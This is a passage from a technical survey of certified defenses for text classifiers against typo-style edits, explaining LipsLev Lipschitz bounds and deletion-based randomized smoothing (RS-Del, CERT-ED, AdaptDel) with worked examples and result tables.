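2. A convolutional layer with a window of $q$ positions uses each vector $q$ times, multiplying it by a different matrix $K_1,\dots,K_q$ each time. It can therefore enlarge a change by at most a factor of $M(K)=\lVert K_1\rVert_p+\dots+\lVert K_q\rVert_p$. The ReLU function and the sum over positions do not enlarge it.
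3. The margin between labels $y$ and $c$ depends on the difference between their weight vectors, which contributes the factor $\lVert w_y-w_c\rVert_r$.

Multiplying the factors gives the theorem. For any two texts $P$ and $Q$, with $g_{y,c}$ for the margin and $d$ for the Levenshtein distance,

$$|g_{y,c}(P)-g_{y,c}(Q)|\;\le\;G_{y,c}\,d(P,Q),\qquad G_{y,c}=\lVert w_y-w_c\rVert_r\,\Big(\prod_{i}M(K^{(i)})\Big)\,M(E).$$

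The product runs over the convolutional layers. The number $p$ sets how lengths are measured, with $p=2$ for ordinary length, and $r$ satisfies $1/p+1/r=1$. The certified radius is the smallest value of

$$\left\lfloor\frac{g_{y,c}(P)}{G_{y,c}}\right\rfloor$$

over all the other labels $c$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

In a made-up example, a network has one convolutional layer, $M(E)=1.5$, and a window of five positions whose matrices each have size 0.4, so $M(K)=5\times0.4=2$. If the weight vectors for "sports" and "business" differ by 0.5, then $G=0.5\times2\times1.5=1.5$. An article that scores 4.0 points higher for "sports" than for "business" has a radius of $\lfloor4.0/1.5\rfloor=2$ against "business". If its radius is 5 against "world" and 3 against "science", its certified radius is 2, the smallest of the three.

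The constant is a product of worst cases that may never occur together, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. On SST-2, an ordinarily trained network with $p=2$ reached 87.2% accuracy on held-out data, but its constant was 129 and no sentence had a certificate. Penalizing large constants during training produced either a network with almost no certificates or one that gave nearly every sentence the same label. LipsLev instead divides each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps the constant at 1 or below, but accuracy fell to 66.6%.

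Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with a single convolutional layer on four datasets, using three choices of $p$ per dataset. For each dataset, the table shows the network on which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit. All figures are percentages of test texts. The exact column comes from trying every possible one-edit change. Trying every pair of edits took too long, so the Charmer column gives accuracy under that attack instead.

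| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, 1 edit | Charmer, 2 edits | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 46.5 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 26.1 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 79.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

On AG-News, 23% of the articles are safe against any one edit but are not certified. On SST-2, the certificates are of little use. A program that gave every sentence the more common label would be right on about 55.7% of them, and no edit could change its answer. Its certified accuracy would be three times LipsLev's best at one edit and about 30 times its best at two. With another choice of $p$, intervals certified 33.9% of SST-2 sentences at one edit, still far below 55.7%. The strong results on Fake-News come from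 only 50 test articles.

Swapping two letters counts as two Levenshtein edits, so only the last column covers it. LipsLev can therefore certify fewer than 2% of SST-2 sentences against a swap.

Longer texts are easier to certify. For the network with $p=2$, the SST-2 sentences with a certificate for one edit averaged 127 characters, and the others averaged 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text.

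LipsLev needs one run of the network per text, and in the reported timings it is about 900 to 140,000 times faster than trying every single-character edit. It can also certify a radius above one, where there would be far too many texts to check individually.

In the same experiments, accuracy under Charmer's one-edit attack was never more than 0.2 points above the exact robust accuracy, so its greedy search misses almost nothing at one edit on these small character-level networks. This doesn't show how much it misses at ten edits or on a subword classifier.

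### Voting on copies with missing words

Both previous methods require access to the network's internals and bounds on every layer. *Randomized smoothing* requires only the classifier's predicted labels. It classifies many randomly damaged copies of the input and returns the most common label. If a small change to the input barely changes the distribution of damaged copies, it can only slightly change the vote.

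*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to sequences. It damages the input only by deletion, removing each element independently with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ and keeping the rest in order. The elements may be bytes, characters or words, and the classifier can be of any kind.

It is not obvious why deleting words should also protect against inserted and replaced ones. The explanation uses the *longest common subsequence* of two texts, the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Take "a charming and affecting journey" and an altered version with "chxarming". Their longest common subsequence is "a and affecting journey". With $p_{\mathrm{del}}=0.9$:

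1. In 90% of the copies of the original, "charming" is missing, and what remains is a random selection from the four shared words.
2. In 90% of the copies of the altered text, "chxarming" is missing, and what remains is a random selection from the same four words, with the same probabilities.
3. The classifier therefore gets the same inputs equally often in these copies and casts the same votes. Only the other 10% can differ.
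4. Suppose "positive" wins 99% of the votes on the original. At least 89% of all copies then both lack "charming" and get a "positive" vote. The altered text produces the same copies just as often, so "positive" wins at least 89% of its votes too.

The attacker's choice of replacement makes no difference, because the argument covers only the copies from which the new word has disappeared.

With more edits, fewer copies are free of all of them. The probability that six particular words are all missing is $0.9^6=0.531$. The effect on the vote depends on the kind of edit:

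- *Six words replaced.* In 53.1% of the original's copies, all six old words are missing. Even if all the wrong votes fall among these copies, "positive" keeps 53.1% − 1% = 52.1% of the total.
- *Six words inserted.* In 53.1% of the altered text's copies, all six new words are missing, and the rest is a copy of the original. "Positive" wins 99% of those votes, which is 52.6% of the total.
- *Six words deleted.* The copies of the shortened text are like those copies of the original from which the six words happen to be missing. At most 0.01/0.531, or 1.9%, of them can have a wrong vote, which leaves "positive" with at least 98.1%.

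Substitutions are the worst case, so they set the radius for the Levenshtein distance. Write $\mu$ for the winning label's share of the votes on the original text. After any $r$ edits, its share is at least

$$\mu-1+p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}.$$

The label is safe as long as this stays above the share $\nu$ that it needs to win, normally 0.5 for two labels. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

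$$r^{*}=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1+\nu-\mu)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

With $p_{\mathrm{del}}=0.9$, $\mu=0.99$ and $\nu=0.5$, the numerator is $\log0.51=-0.673$ and the denominator is $\log0.9=-0.105$. The ratio is 6.39, which rounds down to a radius of 6. After a seventh edit, the guaranteed share would be 46.8%, below $\nu$.

The deletion rate limits the radius. Even with a unanimous vote, $r^{*}$ cannot exceed $\log0.5/\log p_{\mathrm{del}}$, which rounds down to 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires a classifier that can work from fewer words.

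The bound uses only the classifier's vote share, so it must hold even for a classifier whose mistakes fall in the worst possible places. A real classifier is probably safe against more edits than the certificate covers. Researchers can often compute the best possible bound of this kind for images, but RS-Del reports that the standard method is intractable for edit distance and uses a looser bound.

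### Estimating the vote

A text of 200 words has $2^{200}$ possible selections of words, too many to compute the vote share exactly, so the procedure estimates it from a random sample. In the text experiments below, it uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate a 95% confidence lower limit for the winning share, which determines the radius. Even if all 4,000 copies vote the same way, this limit is only about 99.9%, so a deletion rate of 50% gives a radius of 0 in practice even though the ceiling is 1.

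For any given text, there is at most a 5% chance that the sample leads to a certificate with too large a radius. Taking more copies can reduce this risk.

The certificate also applies to the vote over all possible copies, while a running system votes over only a sample of them. At the edge of the radius, the winning share may be as low as 52.1%, and a sample of 1,000 copies would then produce the wrong majority about 9% of the time. This is the worst case, and a larger sample lowers the error rate, but a system with a valid certificate can still occasionally give a wrong label.

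Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the sequences are the bytes of program files. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same kind of network without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, almost the maximum of 138 possible at that rate. But 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, and a single typo affects a much larger share of a film review.

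They also changed the share of votes that each label needs, which would suit a spam filter because spammers want spam labeled legitimate and few people have a reason to want the reverse. Suppose the filter labels a message spam whenever at least 10% of its copies get that label. With $\nu=0.1$, $\mu=0.99$ and $p_{\mathrm{del}}=0.9$, the radius for a spam message rises from 6 to 20, while the radius for a legitimate message, which now needs 90% of the votes, falls from 6 to 0. In the malware tests, this kind of change raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing overall accuracy. The text versions of the method use the ordinary majority.

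### Results on text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to more than two labels and tested it on text. If the runner-up has a share of at most $\mu'$, the radius is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\log\big(1-\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')\big)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

If the top label gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, the radius is 3 at a deletion rate of 90%. Combining all the other labels into one with 30% would give a radius of 2.

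The method splits the text at spaces, deletes words at random, joins the rest together and classifies the result with RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with missing words because ordinary classifiers do badly on such texts. The five datasets are AG-News, IMDB, emails from the SpamAssassin project, LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). Each cell below gives standard accuracy in percent, followed by the median certified radius in words. The first row is RoBERTa without smoothing.

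| Words deleted | Highest possible radius | AG-News (38 words) | IMDB (231) | SpamAssassin (228) | LUN (270) | SatNews (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 94.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 94.8 / 0 | 94.3 / 0 | 98.2 / 0 | 99.3 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3 / 2 | 89.6 / 1 | 97.8 / 3 | 98.9 / 3 | 95.6 / 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7 / 3 | 88.3 / 2 | 97.8 / 6 | 98.3 / 6 | 93.2 / 5 |
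| 95% | 13 | 87.8 / 3 | 85.6 / 3 | 97.8 / 10 | 96.1 / 10 | 92.1 / 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1 / 0 | 68.0 / 6 | 84.2 / 25 | 86.9 / 19 | 85.8 / 16 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, an average AG-News article keeps fewer than four words, yet the vote over RoBERTa's predictions still identifies the topic of 91.7% of articles. At 99%, most copies of an article are empty, and accuracy falls to that of random guessing among the four topics.

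IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails but have much smaller radii. Evidence of topic or spam is spread throughout a text, so almost any selection of its words leads to the same label. A film review may praise the acting and complain about the plot, which makes the votes closer. Huang and colleagues add that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single word such as "not".

On sentiment tasks, large word radii also cover edits that change the correct label, such as "not good" to "now good". *RS-Del*, by Huang and colleagues, gives the example of "He likes cat", which one word edit turns into "He hates cat". A certificate for two words covers every pair of changes, including those that reverse the review. In spam and news texts of several hundred words, a few changed words seldom alter the correct label, so the certificate comes much closer to the protection a user wants.

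Older smoothing methods for text replace random words with a mask symbol. RanMASK, the main one in the CERT-ED comparison, certifies only substitutions, so its guarantee doesn't cover even a single inserted word. The two methods had similar accuracy, but CERT-ED's certificates covered more altered texts on four of the five datasets. A radius of 2 on AG-News covers more than $10^{12}$ versions of an article, assuming, as the paper does, a vocabulary of 50,265 words. CERT-ED also ran about three times faster, because deleting words shortens the input and masking them doesn't.

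The study also attacked the smoothed classifiers with DeepWordBug. At a deletion rate of 90%, accuracy under attack was higher than for ordinary RoBERTa on every dataset:

| Dataset | RoBERTa, attacked | CERT-ED, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5 | 56.9 |
| IMDB | 30.0 | 49.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 80.2 | 94.3 |
| LUN | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| SatNews | 61.4 | 81.8 |

These upper bounds on robust accuracy are probably loose, because DeepWordBug picks its typos at random and the study counted any attack that ran for more than ten minutes as a failure. The time limit helps the smoothed classifier more than the ordinary one, because the smoothed classifier runs more slowly.

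### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 95%, an email of 400 words keeps 20, while one of 40 words keeps two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words $n$:

$$\psi(n)=\max\!\Big(p_{\mathrm{lb}},\;1-\frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{lb}}$ is the lowest deletion rate allowed, and $k$ is the number of words that an average text keeps at that rate. If texts average 200 words and $p_{\mathrm{lb}}=0.9$, then $k=20$. A text of 400 words has a deletion rate of 95% and also keeps about 20 words. Any text shorter than 200 words has a rate of 90%. The lower limit prevents short texts from having a radius of zero.

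The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because inserting or deleting words now changes the deletion rate, so the shared words no longer have the same probability of appearing in copies of the original and of the altered text. AdaptDel corrects for this by assuming that the "positive" votes fall on the copies whose probability drops most. The bound depends only on the vote share and the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. For each radius in turn, the procedure tries every way of dividing the edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, and it stops when one of these divisions could change the label.

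A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the training texts by length and searches, for each group, for the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above a chosen level. That level was 40% on the five-label Yelp reviews and 75% on the other datasets.

Huang and colleagues compared both versions with CERT-ED and RanMASK on Yelp, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN. The mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average, and standard accuracy fell by no more than two points. They report that the median number of altered texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. On SpamAssassin, each extra word in the radius adds about seven orders of magnitude to CERT-ED's count, so 30 orders correspond to only roughly four more words. The gains were largest for long texts, as the design would suggest.

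### Words, characters and subword tokens

These radii are measured in words, while the budgets in most of the attacks described so far are measured in characters. A certificate from random deletion is measured in the unit the method deletes, so comparing it with a character budget requires a conversion unless that unit is characters.

A certificate for word edits also covers character edits, because each character edit amounts to at most two word edits. Changing a letter inside a word replaces one word, which is one word edit. Inserting a space turns "charming" into "ch arming", which replaces one word and inserts another. Deleting the space in "truly charming" replaces one word and deletes another. So $k$ character edits amount to at most $2k$ word edits, and a word certificate of radius $r$ covers every combination of up to $\lfloor r/2\rfloor$ character edits.

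The median radius of 2 on AG-News converts to one character edit. For SpamAssassin and LUN, the median radius of 10 words at a 95% deletion rate converts to five character edits, and for SatNews the median of 8 converts to four.

The certificate is much stronger against an attacker who leaves the spaces alone, because it then covers any number of typos in up to $r$ words. A swap, an accent, a changed first letter, a run of repeated letters and a word made entirely of look-alike characters each count as one word edit. These edits defeated the corrector and the robust encoding, and the certificate covers them without a list of permitted characters. But an attacker who removes every space from a 20-word message makes 20 word edits, which is far outside the radius.

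The conversion allows a rough comparison with LipsLev on AG-News. With CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 80%, at least half of the articles have a radius of 2 or more, and the classifier gets at most 6.7% of all articles wrong. At least 43% of the articles are therefore both correctly classified and certified against any one character edit. The true figure is probably well above 43%, though it carries the 5% risk of error for each text. LipsLev certifies 38.8%, with a classifier that is more than 18 points less accurate on clean text. LipsLev does better at two character edits, which require a radius of 4, because a deletion rate of 80% limits CERT-ED to a radius of 3. CERT-ED would need a higher deletion rate to certify any articles against two edits.

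Deleting characters instead of words would make the conversion unnecessary, and Huang and colleagues note that CERT-ED allows it. Their experiments delete only words, probably for good reason. At a deletion rate of 90%, "the movie was miserable" would keep about two of its 23 characters. Even a news article would be reduced to about two dozen unconnected letters, and a classifier could hardly learn to recognise its topic from them.

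Deleting subword tokens doesn't solve the problem either. As with "natuee", one typo can require several token edits, and there is no small fixed limit on how many. A certificate that counts subword tokens therefore can't easily be converted into one that counts typos.

### What each certificate needs and costs

| | Intervals, adapted to all edits | LipsLev | CERT-ED and AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|---|
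| Classifiers tested | Convolutional, reading characters | Convolutional, reading characters | RoBERTa, reading subword tokens |
| Guarantee | Certain | Certain | 95% confidence for each text |
| Unit of the budget | Characters | Characters | Words |
| Largest budget | One edit | No fixed limit | Set by the deletion rate |
| Runs of the classifier per text | Up to 33,742 (SST-2) or 85,686 (AG-News) | 1 | 5,000, on shortened text |

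None of the interval or Lipschitz results in this section covers character edits to the input of a transformer with a subword tokenizer, such as BERT. Researchers have used intervals and related methods to certify transformers, but against synonym substitutions from a short list, which keep the number of positions the same.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending LipsLev. Their chain of bounds would need a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer, which no one knows how to compute. Feeding characters directly to a transformer without a tokenizer works poorly on tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the network needs changes before such a proof is possible. Researchers have made such changes for images, but extending them from pixel distances to edit distance is not straightforward.

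Random deletion avoids all three obstacles because it removes words before the tokenizer runs and uses only the model's output labels. In principle, it could work with a large language model available only through an online interface, but each certified text would take 5,000 queries, and the model would have to label fragments with nine words in ten missing. CERT-ED and AdaptDel fine-tuned their models to do this, and neither tested a model larger than RoBERTa.
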